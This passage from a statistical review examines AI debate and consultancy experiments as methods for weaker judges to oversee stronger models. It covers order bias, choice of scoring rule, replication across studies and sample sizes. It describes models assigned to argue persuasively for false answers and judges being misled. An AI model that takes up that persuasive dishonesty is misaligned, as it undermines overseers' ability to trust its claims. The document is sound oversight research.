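In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested several other features of the set-up and found that most had little effect. Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did letting the second debater see the first one's argument in each round instead of having both write at once. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech didn't substantially improve the judge's accuracy over using a single draft. Showing the judge up to six worked examples didn't significantly help either.

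Asking the judge to reason in writing before deciding tended to lower accuracy or make no difference. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that a weak judge relies on its own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate. The 2024 judges were far weaker than current ones, so this result may not hold today. In the 2026 experiments, judges that reliably did their own checking were more successful.

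These tests are less reassuring about reversals than they look. If we assume that two settings give different results on a quarter of questions, the interval for the difference between them is about ±5 points on the 384 hidden-text questions and ±4 on the 640 questions with nothing hidden. The tests would therefore usually miss a 3-point effect, which is large enough to change the sign of many of the gaps in this literature.

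They also mostly check whether a setting changes the judge's accuracy, while a reversal depends on whether it changes accuracy more under one protocol than another. The simpler Qwen prompt halved debate's lead, but it moved the judge's score after debate by 1.4 points, which is within sampling error, so a test confined to debate would have missed the effect on the lead.

### Which answer comes first

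Many language models favor an answer because of where it appears. Khan and colleagues found this answer-order bias in all their model judges. It was worst in GPT-3.5-Turbo and hardly affected people judging debates. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers were swapped, while remaining more than 98% confident. An earlier base version of GPT-4 always picked the first answer.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under noise, shows how this affects accuracy. Suppose the judge forms an impression of how much better the first answer looks than the second. The impression varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, around +d′/2 if the first answer is correct and −d′/2 if the second is, where d′ measures how well the judge can tell the answers apart. An unbiased judge picks the first answer when the impression is above zero, and a biased judge picks it when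 the impression is above −c, so a positive c favors the first answer.

When the correct answer comes first, the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/2 + c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When it comes second, the probability is Φ(d′/2 − c). If each order occurs half the time, accuracy is

½ [ Φ(d′/2 + c) + Φ(d′/2 − c) ].

The table shows the results for a judge with d′ = 1.5.

| Bias towards the first answer (c) | Accuracy, correct answer always first | Accuracy, correct answer always second | Accuracy, balanced order |
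|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 60% | 75% |
| 1 | 96% | 40% | 68% |

A strongly biased judge loses 9 points in a balanced experiment but appears to gain 19 points if the researchers always put the correct answer first.

According to Kenton and colleagues, who cite private communication, Khan's team always put the correct answer first in their single-order runs. Khan and colleagues judged their main debates in both orders and warned that accuracy might otherwise be artificially inflated. The problem therefore doesn't affect their headline results, but it would affect any figure taken from a single-order run.

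Order bias distorts comparisons between protocols when its strength differs between them, and Kenton and colleagues found that judges were often more biased in debate than in other protocols. In an invented example, debate raises d′ from 1.2 to 1.5 but also introduces a bias of c = 1 toward the first answer, while the unaided judge has no bias. With balanced order, debate scores 68% and the unaided judge 73%, even though debate made the judge better at telling the answers apart. If the correct answer always came first, debate would appear to lead by 23 points, so order alone can change the sign of the gap.

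Two common remedies stop the inflation but do not restore the lost accuracy. Khan and colleagues showed each finished debate to the judge twice, swapping the speakers' order the second time. Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate for the reverse order and compared this with randomizing the position of the correct answer. Mean accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods, although using both orders reduced the variance slightly. Kenton and colleagues conclude that randomizing is enough.

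That conclusion holds on average, but with a small question set, random ordering can put the correct answer first too often. For the judge with c = 1 and 128 questions, accuracy has a standard error of 4.1 points under random ordering. Putting the correct answer first on exactly 64 questions would cut that to 3.3 points without adding questions.

To recover the lost accuracy, researchers would need to combine the judge's two impressions before taking a verdict, for example by averaging its stated probabilities over both answer orders. In this model, the bias then cancels and the judge is right at least 77% of the time.

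The formula also helps interpret the results for Gemma-3-4B in the study by Carro and colleagues, where its accuracy fell to 47.5%, mainly because of debates with the true argument second. A judge that ignored the content and always chose the first speaker would score 50% in a balanced experiment, which is within sampling error of 47.5%. Debate did lower Gemma's accuracy, so the measured gap is real, but Gemma may have stopped using the arguments' content when given two of them, rather than being persuaded by the false ones.

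Elasky and colleagues always placed the critic's speech after the proposer's when both spoke at the same time. If a judge favors the last speaker, some of debate's effect in their experiments could come from position. Swapping the order of the speeches would show whether it does, and would require only rerunning the judge on existing transcripts.

### Macro-F1 against accuracy

A commenter on the forum post objected to scoring with macro-F1. Judges tend to agree with a lone consultant, so they say "correct" more often after consultancy than after debate. Macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. Debate could therefore score higher even if the judge learned nothing from either protocol.

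The objection is right about how the score works. Take 100 solutions, of which 50 are correct, and a judge that says "correct" at random 90 times. On average it accepts 45 correct solutions and 45 incorrect ones:

- F1 for "correct" verdicts is 2 × 45 / (90 + 50) = 0.64.
- F1 for "incorrect" verdicts is 2 × 5 / (10 + 50) = 0.17.
- Macro-F1 is the average, about 0.40.

A judge that says "correct" at random 50 times scores 0.50. Both judges have an accuracy of 50%, and neither knows anything, yet they are 10 points apart. (The commenter put the lower score at 0.18, which is too low for macro-F1.)

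Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and replied with two checks. First, they calculated what judges answering at random would score if they said "correct" as often as the real judge did. In the larger Qwen pairing on code, 73.7% of solutions were correct, and the judge said "correct" 79.0% of the time after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. This difference accounts for about 1 point of a 14-point gap.

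Their second check used Youden's J, which adds the share of correct solutions the judge accepts to the share of incorrect ones it rejects, then subtracts 1. It is zero for a judge that guesses at random, no matter how often that judge accepts. Debate's lead on this measure was significant in all five pairings where macro-F1 had shown a benefit, including the two from mathematics.

These checks rule out the claim that both protocols are uninformative. They don't show that the whole gap comes from better judgment. Leaning towards one verdict doesn't affect J when a judge is guessing, but it lowers J when the judge has some skill, just as answer-order bias lowers accuracy in the table above.

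The published verdict rates and macro-F1 scores imply that the larger Qwen judge accepted about 95% of correct solutions under both protocols, but accepted about 62% of incorrect solutions after consultancy and 33% after debate. These estimates reproduce the reported accuracy gap of 7.6 points. In the signal detection model, where c now measures the lean towards "correct", d′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.1 from consultancy to debate, and c fell from about 1.0 to 0.6. Debate led by 14 points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect solutions rejected. The smaller bias alone would have produced roughly 5 of those points. So perhaps two-thirds of the gain reflects a better ability to tell good solutions from bad, and a third reflects less readiness to agree. This split assumes that the judge's impressions are equally variable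 for correct and incorrect solutions.

The scoring rule has a much larger effect in some pairings. All gaps in the table are debate minus full consultancy, in points.

| Task | Stronger model | Macro-F1 gap | Balanced accuracy gap | Accuracy gap | 95% interval for accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +14.0 | +14.0 | +10.8 | +5.0 to +17.5 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | +15.7 | +13.1 | +10.9 | +4.2 to +17.6 |
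| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | +14.0 | +14.3 | +7.6 | +5.2 to +9.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | +1.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 | −0.4 to +3.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.6 | −2.2 to +3.4 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | +15.5 | +6.3 | +2.5 | +1.0 to +4.1 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | +6.4 | +5.8 | +5.0 | +1.8 to +8.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | +3.4 | +2.3 | +1.5 | −0.5 to +3.4 |

The same five gaps are significant on both accuracy and balanced accuracy, so the objection doesn't overturn the main finding. The gap changes sign only for the smaller Qwen pair on code, where every version of the gap is close to zero.

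But which pairing benefits most from debate depends on the scoring rule. On mathematics, debate's lead with Qwen3.5-122B is more than twice its lead with gpt-oss when measured by macro-F1, but half as large when measured by accuracy.

The discrepancy arises because macro-F1 is very sensitive to a few changed verdicts when a judge rarely says "incorrect". Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 80. If debate leads it to reject 5 of the 20 wrong solutions instead of 2, those three changed verdicts raise accuracy by 3 points, balanced accuracy by 7.5 and macro-F1 by about 12.

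Elasky and colleagues reasonably object to plain accuracy. A judge that always agreed with Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time on the logic puzzles, with a macro-F1 of only 0.378, and in training it would reward every mistake. But accuracy has a direct meaning as the share of rewards that are right, while macro-F1 doesn't correspond to any obvious measure of the harm errors do. Reporting the two acceptance rates separately would let readers decide how much each kind of error matters.

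When open consultancy is the baseline, the choice between accuracy and balanced accuracy can reverse the ranking. Suppose the stronger model is right 88% of the time, as it was on the hidden-text tasks of Kenton and colleagues. Suppose also that the judge agrees with a correct model 90% of the time in consultancy and 80% in debate, and with an incorrect model 85% of the time in consultancy and 40% in debate. Accuracy is then 81% for consultancy and 78% for debate, but the same verdicts give a balanced accuracy of 52.5% for consultancy and 70% for debate. A developer who expects the stronger model to stay honest would choose consultancy, while one who worries that it might not would choose debate.

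### Scoring the incentive to be truthful

Sudhir and colleagues designed a score for the developer who is worried about honesty. Their agent score difference measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenters run the protocol twice on each question, once with the model, or agent, on each side. If p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the agent argues for it, and p₀ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the agent argues for that, the score is

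log p₁ − log p₀.

A judge that believes a truthful agent with probability p₁ = 0.8 and a lying one with probability p₀ = 0.6 scores about 0.29. A judge that believes everything has p₁ = p₀ = 1 and scores zero. That same judge would have high accuracy with an agent like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose the truth more than 90% of the time in the paper's trials.

In their experiments, they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which avoids infinite scores when a probability is zero and gives a score between −2 and +2. They used 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five versions of the stronger model, three without a calculator and two with one.

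| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

For debate with simultaneous speeches and for the unaided judge, the score equals 4p − 2, where p is the average probability the judge gives to the true answer. The unaided judge's score of 1.24 corresponds to an average of about 81%, and debate's best score of 1.42 to about 86%. Debate leads the unaided judge by 3 to 5 percentage points.

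Sudhir and colleagues conclude that debate beats every other protocol they tested, but they report no confidence intervals. Debate's lead over the unaided judge is 0.13 to 0.19. Assuming the judge's probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1 and the two protocols disagreed on 15% of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.15, so the lead would be roughly one standard error. Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

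Consultancy's deficit of about 1 point is far too large for sampling error of that size to explain, but its cause is less certain. A one-sided argument without questions scored 1.23, so the authors attribute the deficit to the judge's questions, which they think give a consultant more opportunity to mislead. But the two protocols also used different prompts. The consultant was told that its sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct. The model giving a one-sided argument had the debaters' prompt and was told to argue as well as it could for its assigned answer and to find a plausible interpretation that made it right. Running both protocols with the same instructions would show how much of the deficit comes from the questions. The authors acknowledge that the score also depends on how well current models imitate dishonesty when told to,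 a limitation that assigned consultancy and debate share.

Changing the scoring rule takes little work once the individual verdicts exist, but testing another prompt or answer order requires at least another run of the judge. Even so, few studies report results for more than one scoring rule, prompt or answer order. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found debate behind consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Their later study with Goyal used different models, tasks and prompts, so prompts are only one of several possible reasons for the change in results.

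## Whether rankings repeat across separate studies

Correcting for multiple tests does not account for choices that stayed the same throughout a study. If one model wrote every argument and one prompt instructed every judge, the gap between protocols may be due to that model or prompt, however small the p-value. Another study with different models, prompts and questions can show whether the ranking repeats.

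The gap that a study measures has three parts:

measured gap = μ + u + e.

Here μ is the average true gap over all the studies researchers might reasonably run, u is the difference between this study's true gap and that average, and e is the sampling error. A p-value accounts only for e. Suppose, for illustration, that debate leads by 5 points on average, true gaps vary between studies with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each study has a standard error of 3 points. Two such studies would rank the protocols in opposite orders 31% of the time. With unlimited questions in both, they would still do so 27% of the time, because their true gaps would have opposite signs.

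Even when a reversal between two studies is real, researchers can't identify its cause from those two results alone. If the studies differ in models, dataset, debate format, baseline and scoring rule, any one of these differences, or several together, could have reversed the ranking. With two options for each choice, there are 32 possible combinations, and the studies cover only two of them. To find out which differences matter, researchers have to change one choice and hold the other four fixed.

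### Two null results on QuALITY

The longest series of similar experiments uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Samuel Bowman co-wrote all four main papers in the series, so they aren't fully independent of each other.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 freelance writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with up to three quotations. 194 crowd workers chose between the two answers, with three workers judging each question in each condition. They had 90 seconds and could search the whole story. The released data cover 1,472 questions.

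The paper reports accuracy separately for three groups of questions. If half the questions belong to the first group, as the paper indicates, and the rest are split evenly between the other two, workers' overall accuracy rose from about 67% with the story alone to about 73% with quotations added. Adding arguments to the quotations did not raise it further (about 71%). Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, called the result a "very slight update" towards debate being hard to use in practice.

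*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals, which didn't help either. The researchers kept the more accurate half of 32 trial judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. Excluding abstentions, their final accuracy was 77.7% with arguments and 81.0% without. When the researchers paid judges more to abstain if unsure, the figures were 82.9% and 83.0%. A within-judge analysis of variance found no significant effect of the arguments.

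### Two later results in favor of debate

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A judge could question the debaters after each round and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round. The baseline was assigned consultancy, in which the consultant had twice as much space per round as a debater.

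Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). These figures are consistent with 130 and 71 correct verdicts. On those counts, the 95% interval for debate's lead runs from very near zero to 21 percentage points, and one more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised the p-value to 0.06. If the true gap were as large as the measured one, an exact repeat of the study would reach significance only about 53% of the time.

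The verdicts were not independent, because the same people judged many sessions and some questions were repeated. Michael and colleagues fitted a model that allows for differences in skill between judges and got p = 0.0487. They also found that verdicts on the same question or story varied about as much as verdicts overall, so clustering was probably mild. Two other problems are harder to correct for. The debates began in February 2023 and the consultancies only in June, so judges had more practice with debate. Six participants also belonged to the research team, and the two judges who got all 36 of their debates right were both authors.

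Whether the result survives correction for multiple comparisons depends on the analysis plan. The researchers expected this difference in advance and treated it as their main comparison, so p = 0.04 can stand without correction. However, they also ran both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. If the human and GPT-4 comparisons are corrected together, the Holm threshold is 0.025, and p = 0.04 does not meet it.

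Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant, choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. The test set had 153 questions, each about a different story, and 21 people made 953 judgments across all protocols. Accuracy was 88% after debate and 78% after consultancy, against 60% for people who got no help. Debate was more accurate than consultancy both when people only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). Both results remain significant after a Holm correction for two tests, the second narrowly.

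The main text doesn't name the test or give the intervals. If the 10-point gap is the one for finished transcripts, p = 0.001 implies a standard error of about 3 points. That standard error could be too small, since each question received about six judgments.

| Experiment | Comparison | Questions | Judges | Judgments | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, 2022 | Arguments and quotations against quotations alone | 1,472 | 194 | About 4,400 per condition | −2.6 | −4.5 to −0.7 |
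| Two turns, 2022 | Same, with rebuttals | Not stated | 16 | Not stated | −3.3 and 0.0 | Not stated |
| Human debaters, 2023 | Debate against consultancy | About 107 and 61 | 19 | 154 and 96 | +10.5 | 0 to +21 |
| GPT-4 debaters, 2023 | Debate against consultancy | About 75 and 76 | 19 | 87 and 76 | −2.1 | −15 to +10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, 2024 | Debate against consultancy | 153 | 21 | 953 across all protocols | +10 | +4 to +16 |

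The intervals are calculated from the published counts, percentages and p-values, and the first treats every judgment as independent. If correlation between judgments that share a story or worker doubled the standard error, the first interval would run from about −6 to +1.

### Could the early studies have missed a 10-point gap?

The early studies were probably large enough to detect gaps the size of the later ones. If judgments were independent, the one-turn study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.7 points. Doubling the standard error raises the detectable gap to 5.3 points, still about half the size of the later gaps.

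The two-turn study is harder to assess without the number of questions. Its bonus calculations assume 200 responses per judge, and its test statistics imply that 13 judges were analyzed. If each of them gave 200 final verdicts, half with arguments and half without, the smallest gap the study could reliably detect was about 5 points, or 6 if the arguments helped some judges more than others. By contrast, the 2023 study that found the gap had only about a 46% chance of detecting a true 10-point lead.

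So a lack of questions doesn't explain the change from no effect to a lead for debate. The studies also measured different gaps. The 2022 baseline was a judge with the story and the quotations but no arguments, and neither study tested consultancy. The nearest equivalent in the 2024 study is the comparison with unaided judges, where debate led by 28 points. Michael and colleagues name three more differences. Their debates could always run for another round, so a debater could always rebut a lie. Their judges could ask questions but couldn't skim the story, and skimming may have helped the 2022 judges more than the arguments did.

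The last of these seems the most likely explanation, because quotations alone raised accuracy by about 6 points even when judges could search the story, and judges who can't search it have no other evidence. But no study in the series varied only access to the story. The second difference looks less important, because Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy after debate whether or not people could ask questions.

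Michael has also argued that an experiment like this can miss a real benefit. Each human debate took about two hours of people's time, so samples are small. The debaters' only advantage was access to a story that takes about half an hour to read, and debate should help more when the gap in knowledge is larger. Consultancy is also a strong baseline when a persistent judge can keep questioning the consultant.

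These are good reasons to give a small study's null result little weight, but they don't make a positive result from the same study more reliable. If debate's true lead were 5 points, statistically significant results from studies the size of the 2023 one would average about 13 points.

The search for a suitable task matters too. After the second null result, Bowman wrote that the group was still optimistic about debate, though not on this task under those limits, and was quickly trying other settings. Khan's team spent a few unsuccessful weeks on tasks with no hidden information before moving to QuALITY. Researchers have good reason to find a setting where a method works before studying it closely, but settings found this way are not a random sample of tasks, and a statistical correction within each paper can't account for the abandoned ones.

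### People judging debate and consultancy

Debate's lead over assigned consultancy repeats fairly well among human judges. The table lists three estimates of this lead. A fourth, from the final accuracies that Carro and colleagues report, is 8.9 points, with an interval from −6 to +24. The precision-weighted average of the four estimates is about 8 points, with an interval from +4 to +13.

The four estimates differ by no more than chance would produce (p = 0.37 for a test of whether they share one true gap), but with so few estimates, the test would miss moderate variation. The 2024 study also supplies more than half the weight in the average.

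In one of the four comparisons, Michael and colleagues found consultancy slightly ahead of debate when GPT-4 did the arguing. They suggest that more skilled debaters make debate better and consultancy worse. The two gaps between debate and consultancy in their study differ by 12.6 points, which is not statistically significant (standard error 8.3, z = 1.5, p = 0.13). GPT-4 was also a poor debater, with about a third of its quoted material repeating its earlier quotes. Debate led in the 2024 study, which used a newer model and better prompts. The two studies' results with AI debaters have opposite signs, but they don't differ significantly either (z = 1.7).

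The apparent reversal between *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and the later study by Carro and colleagues mostly disappears when we compare only the human judges, who did better after debate in both studies. A possible difference remains between people and one model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the studies also used different topics and debaters.

### Debate behind consultancy in February 2026

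Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose their own positions and showed the judge everything the debaters could see. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The tasks were BigCodeBench+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. In half the conditions a critic responded to one proposed solution, and in the other half two models each proposed and defended a solution. Consultancy had the same number of proposers but no interaction. Debaters and consultants either gave their first speech or wrote four and used the one with the highest score.

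The judge was less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of the 16 conditions, equally accurate in four, and more accurate in one.

The 16 comparisons are not independent, because the one-speech and best-of-four versions used the same solutions and all the formats drew on the same two datasets. If they were independent, an 11-to-1 split would have a p-value of 0.006. If we count only the four combinations of dataset and model pair, the p-value would be 0.125 even if all four agreed. The tests on individual conditions are more useful, and the table applies a correction to each claim.

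| Claim | Tests in family | Reported p-values | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate behind in six of eight two-proposer conditions | 8 | Each significant | All six pass Holm only if they meet thresholds rising from 0.006 to 0.017 |
| Debate ahead in one condition | 16 | < 0.01 | Bonferroni needs 0.003; Holm needs only 0.01 if all 11 deficits have smaller p-values |
| Choosing the best of four speeches changes the gap in four of eight comparisons | 8 | < 0.001 three times, 0.009 once | All four pass Holm |
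| Debate ahead on answer accuracy for the hardest questions | 6, for three levels of difficulty and two measures | < 0.001 | Passes Bonferroni |

The deficit with two proposers is almost certainly real in at least one of the eight tests. If debate and consultancy were equally good, eight independent tests would produce six or more significant results in fewer than one in a million studies. Even if the eight tests were equivalent to only four independent ones, three or more of those four would be significant in only about one in 2,000 studies. Without the individual p-values, though, we can't tell which of the six significant results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

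With the GPT-5 models on BigCodeBench+, the judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions after a two-proposer debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the solutions. When both solutions were wrong, it gave the right verdict 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Debate likely misleads the judge because two confident speakers make it seem that at least one must be right. Both solutions were wrong in only a minority of rounds, since both were correct in 82%, but oversight matters most in those rounds.

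The speeches added little or nothing. The judge that saw only the solutions did as well as or better than the others in nearly every condition. Compared with that baseline, two-proposer consultancy changed 4.6% of verdicts and debate changed 21%. Of the changes after debate, 76% made the verdict worse, a net loss of at least 11 points.

Flaws in the questions can affect results more than all of this. The original BigCodeBench had broken tests in 171 of its 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. Fixing these flaws raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between protocols in this literature.

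### A reversal from choosing better speeches

Debate's only lead appeared after a single choice changed, which makes it easier to interpret than a difference between studies. On ARC-AGI, with one GPT-5 proposer and one speech per turn, the judge scored 72.6% after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. With the best of four speeches, it scored 80.1% after debate and 75.0% after consultancy. The solutions and the judge stayed the same, and debate's score relative to consultancy rose by 10.5 points (p < 0.001).

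The p-value below 0.01 for the 5.1-point lead implies a standard error of at most about 2 points. If the earlier 5.4-point deficit has a similar standard error, both gaps are significant and in opposite directions. A test that requires a positive gap in one condition and a negative gap in the other then gives a p-value of about 0.005. Eight pairs could have shown such a reversal, and multiplying by eight to correct for this gives 0.04. The reversal is therefore still significant at the 0.05 level, but only narrowly, and only if the two standard errors are in fact similar.

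Choosing the best speech seems to help debate on ARC-AGI but hurt it on BigCodeBench+. On ARC-AGI, it improved debate's position relative to consultancy with both GPT-5 and the Qwen models, though Qwen's 8.8-point gain was not enough for debate to overtake consultancy. On BigCodeBench+, with one proposer, it worsened debate's position by 1.9 points with GPT-5 and 2.3 with Qwen. All four changes pass the Holm correction. Elasky and Nakasako attribute the difference to BigCodeBench+ being too easy for GPT-5, which leaves little room for any protocol to help. That explanation fits Qwen less well, because its proposers were both right on only 67% of those problems.

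The ranking of debate and consultancy may also reverse with question difficulty. On the hardest questions, debate led consultancy by 18.4 points on answer accuracy, a separate measure from the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. On easy and medium questions, consultancy led on both measures. The post gives no figures for consultancy's leads, so their statistical reliability can't be tested.

### The same team three months later

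Debate did much better in the study that Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026, but almost everything about the experiment had changed.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models and judges | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano; Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | Five pairings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, and Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B |
| Datasets | BigCodeBench+, ARC-AGI | CodeContests+ (976 problems), ARC-AGI-2 (120 puzzles) |
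| Format | Proposer and critic, or two proposers | Proposer and critic |
| Main baseline | Consultancy with one or two proposers | Consultancy with one proposer |
| Main metric | Accuracy of verdicts | Macro-F1 |
| Debate against consultancy | Behind in 11 of 16, tied in 4, ahead in 1 | Ahead in 3 of 5, no effect in 2 |

The metric can't be the main reason, because the same three pairings show a significant lead for debate in plain accuracy. The format and the baseline can't be the whole reason either, because the February study also tested a proposer and a critic against a single consultant. If a tie in that study means a non-significant difference, debate was behind in five of those eight conditions.

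Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the reversal. On grid puzzles with one proposer and one speech per turn, debate trailed by 5.4 points in February with GPT-5-mini and led by 10.8 in May with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the standard errors are 2 points for the first result and 3.2 for the second, the 16.2-point difference between them is more than four times its standard error.

The remaining possible explanations are the models, the datasets and the prompts, which all changed at once. With Qwen3-4B, the only judge in both studies, debate didn't lead in any of the February conditions, and the gap in May was −0.2 points. This judge therefore showed no reversal, even though the stronger model and the problems had changed. This fits the idea that the judge's ability matters, but one judge with no gain is weak evidence.

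The May explanation, that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, could account for the February results. Elasky and Nakasako could check this by scoring the critics in their existing transcripts. If the February critics were clearly better than their judges, that would count against the explanation. Running GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on the May puzzles with the May prompts would separate the effect of the models from the effects of other differences between the studies.

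### Model judges in other studies

Debate's lead over assigned consultancy has also repeated with models as judges, but the judge's tendency to accept the consultant's answer explains much of it. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Khan and colleagues found 76% accuracy after debate and 54% after consultancy. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael pointed out that this judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which keeps its accuracy after assigned consultancy close to 50%.

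In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the same code on 40 questions without selecting persuasive speeches. The judge was right on 33 questions after debate, 39 after consultancy for the right answer and 13 after consultancy for the wrong one. Consultancy therefore averages 65%, not the 57.5% in Fleming's table, and debate leads by 17.5 points, with an interval of about +3 to +32. The judge sided with the consultant in 66 of 80 sessions. The rerun used the same code, task and judge model, so it mostly rules out a fluke in the questions but provides little evidence about whether other judges would behave the same way.

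Debate's lead is less reliable against tougher baselines. Kenton and colleagues found this with open consultancy, and Jiang and colleagues found it with double consultancy, where the judge reads two independent cases. However, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were more accurate after debate than after double consultancy.

Training is a plausible reason for that difference, because the 2024 study isolated its effect. In the study's one-turn version, debaters never see each other's arguments, so the judge sees the same format in debate and double consultancy. Before training, judges were equally accurate under both. After one set of models was trained to win debates and another to persuade as consultants, judges were more accurate under debate. Jiang and colleagues used finished models with no such training.

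The effect of the arguing model's skill has repeated only in part. In both the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues and the self-play study, judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants lowered judges' accuracy, but in the one-turn version of the self-play study, judges were more accurate with more skilled consultants. Michael's talk describes a judge the team had trained to be better calibrated, so the decline Khan and colleagues found may have come from a judge that was too easy to persuade.

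## How many questions, judges and prompts a reliable ranking needs

Researchers can calculate before an experiment how many questions they need to detect an accuracy gap of a given size. For a 5-point gap, they usually need several times the 128 questions per task that Kenton and colleagues used. But extra questions reduce only some of the noise. If the gap also varies between judges or prompts, the experiment needs several judges and prompts too.

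### Questions needed to detect one gap

A gap is significant when its measured value is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Putting in the standard error of a paired gap and solving for the number of questions gives

n ≈ 7.85 (d − Δ²) / Δ²,

where Δ is the true gap, d is the discordance rate and 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. The table applies this formula to three assumed discordance rates. Its last column uses the stricter threshold of a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, which raises the multiplier from 7.85 to 13.74.

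| True gap (points) | d = 0.13 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.40 | d = 0.25, corrected for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 190 | 310 | 330 |
| 5 | 400 | 780 | 1,250 | 1,360 |
| 3 | 1,130 | 2,170 | 3,480 | 3,800 |
| 2 | 2,540 | 4,900 | 7,840 | 8,570 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions. Correcting for 12 tests costs much less, about 75% more questions.

Miller derives a more general formula that allows for several runs per question, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. In Miller's example, 969 questions, less than half the number in the table, are enough to detect a 3-point gap. The example assumes that scores are exact probabilities, with no randomness from run to run, so the variance per question is only 1/9, whereas right-or-wrong verdicts from a single run are noisier.

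Software can also overestimate how many questions a paired design needs. The default power calculation in the library by Chandrahas assumes two separate sets of questions. For a 5-point gap near 50% accuracy, it would give about 1,560 questions, twice as many as a paired comparison needs at a discordance rate of 0.25.

A reversal costs more to establish than a difference. Suppose debate leads by 5 points on one task and trails by 5 on another, with d = 0.25 on both:

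- Showing that the two gaps differ takes about 390 questions on each task.
- Showing that they have opposite signs takes about 830 on each task, because both gaps must be at least 1.645 standard errors from zero in the same experiment.
- If a single judge out of eight goes against the others by 5 points, the Gail–Simon test needs about 1,500 questions to detect it, assuming the evidence on the other side is strong.

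It is even harder to tell whether a lead on one task disappears on another. If debate leads by 5 points on one task and has no lead on the other, showing that the gaps differ takes about 1,560 questions per task.

### Checking the formula against published results

For 976 questions, the formula gives a minimum detectable gap of 3.2 points at a discordance rate of 0.13 and 4.5 points at 0.25. Elasky and colleagues calculated similar values, 3.3 and 4.6 macro-F1 points, for the same number of programming problems in their two pairings without a gain. The match is only approximate because the formula applies to accuracy, not macro-F1, but it suggests that the assumed rates are reasonable.

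If each problem got one verdict per protocol, their intervals for accuracy imply discordance rates on code of about 0.08 for gpt-oss, 0.13 for the larger Qwen pair and 0.20 for the smaller one. The 0.25 in the table would then be conservative for this kind of task.

For the two pairings tested on 120 logic puzzles, the published intervals imply minimum detectable gaps of about 12 and 14 macro-F1 points. The measured gaps were only slightly larger, at 14.0 and 15.7 points, so they may well overstate the true differences.

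At a discordance rate of 0.25, the 128 questions that Kenton and colleagues used per task could reliably detect a gap of 12 points. Their pooled sets of 384 and 640 questions could detect gaps of 7 and 5.5 points. The sets of 72 to 153 questions that Jiang and colleagues used could detect gaps of 11 to 16 points.

Comparing similar protocols takes fewer questions because their verdicts seldom differ. In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge gave the same verdict on 94–99% of problems after the full debate as after the critic's opening statement. The discordance rate was therefore at most about 0.06, and 1,170 problems would be enough to detect a 2-point gap.

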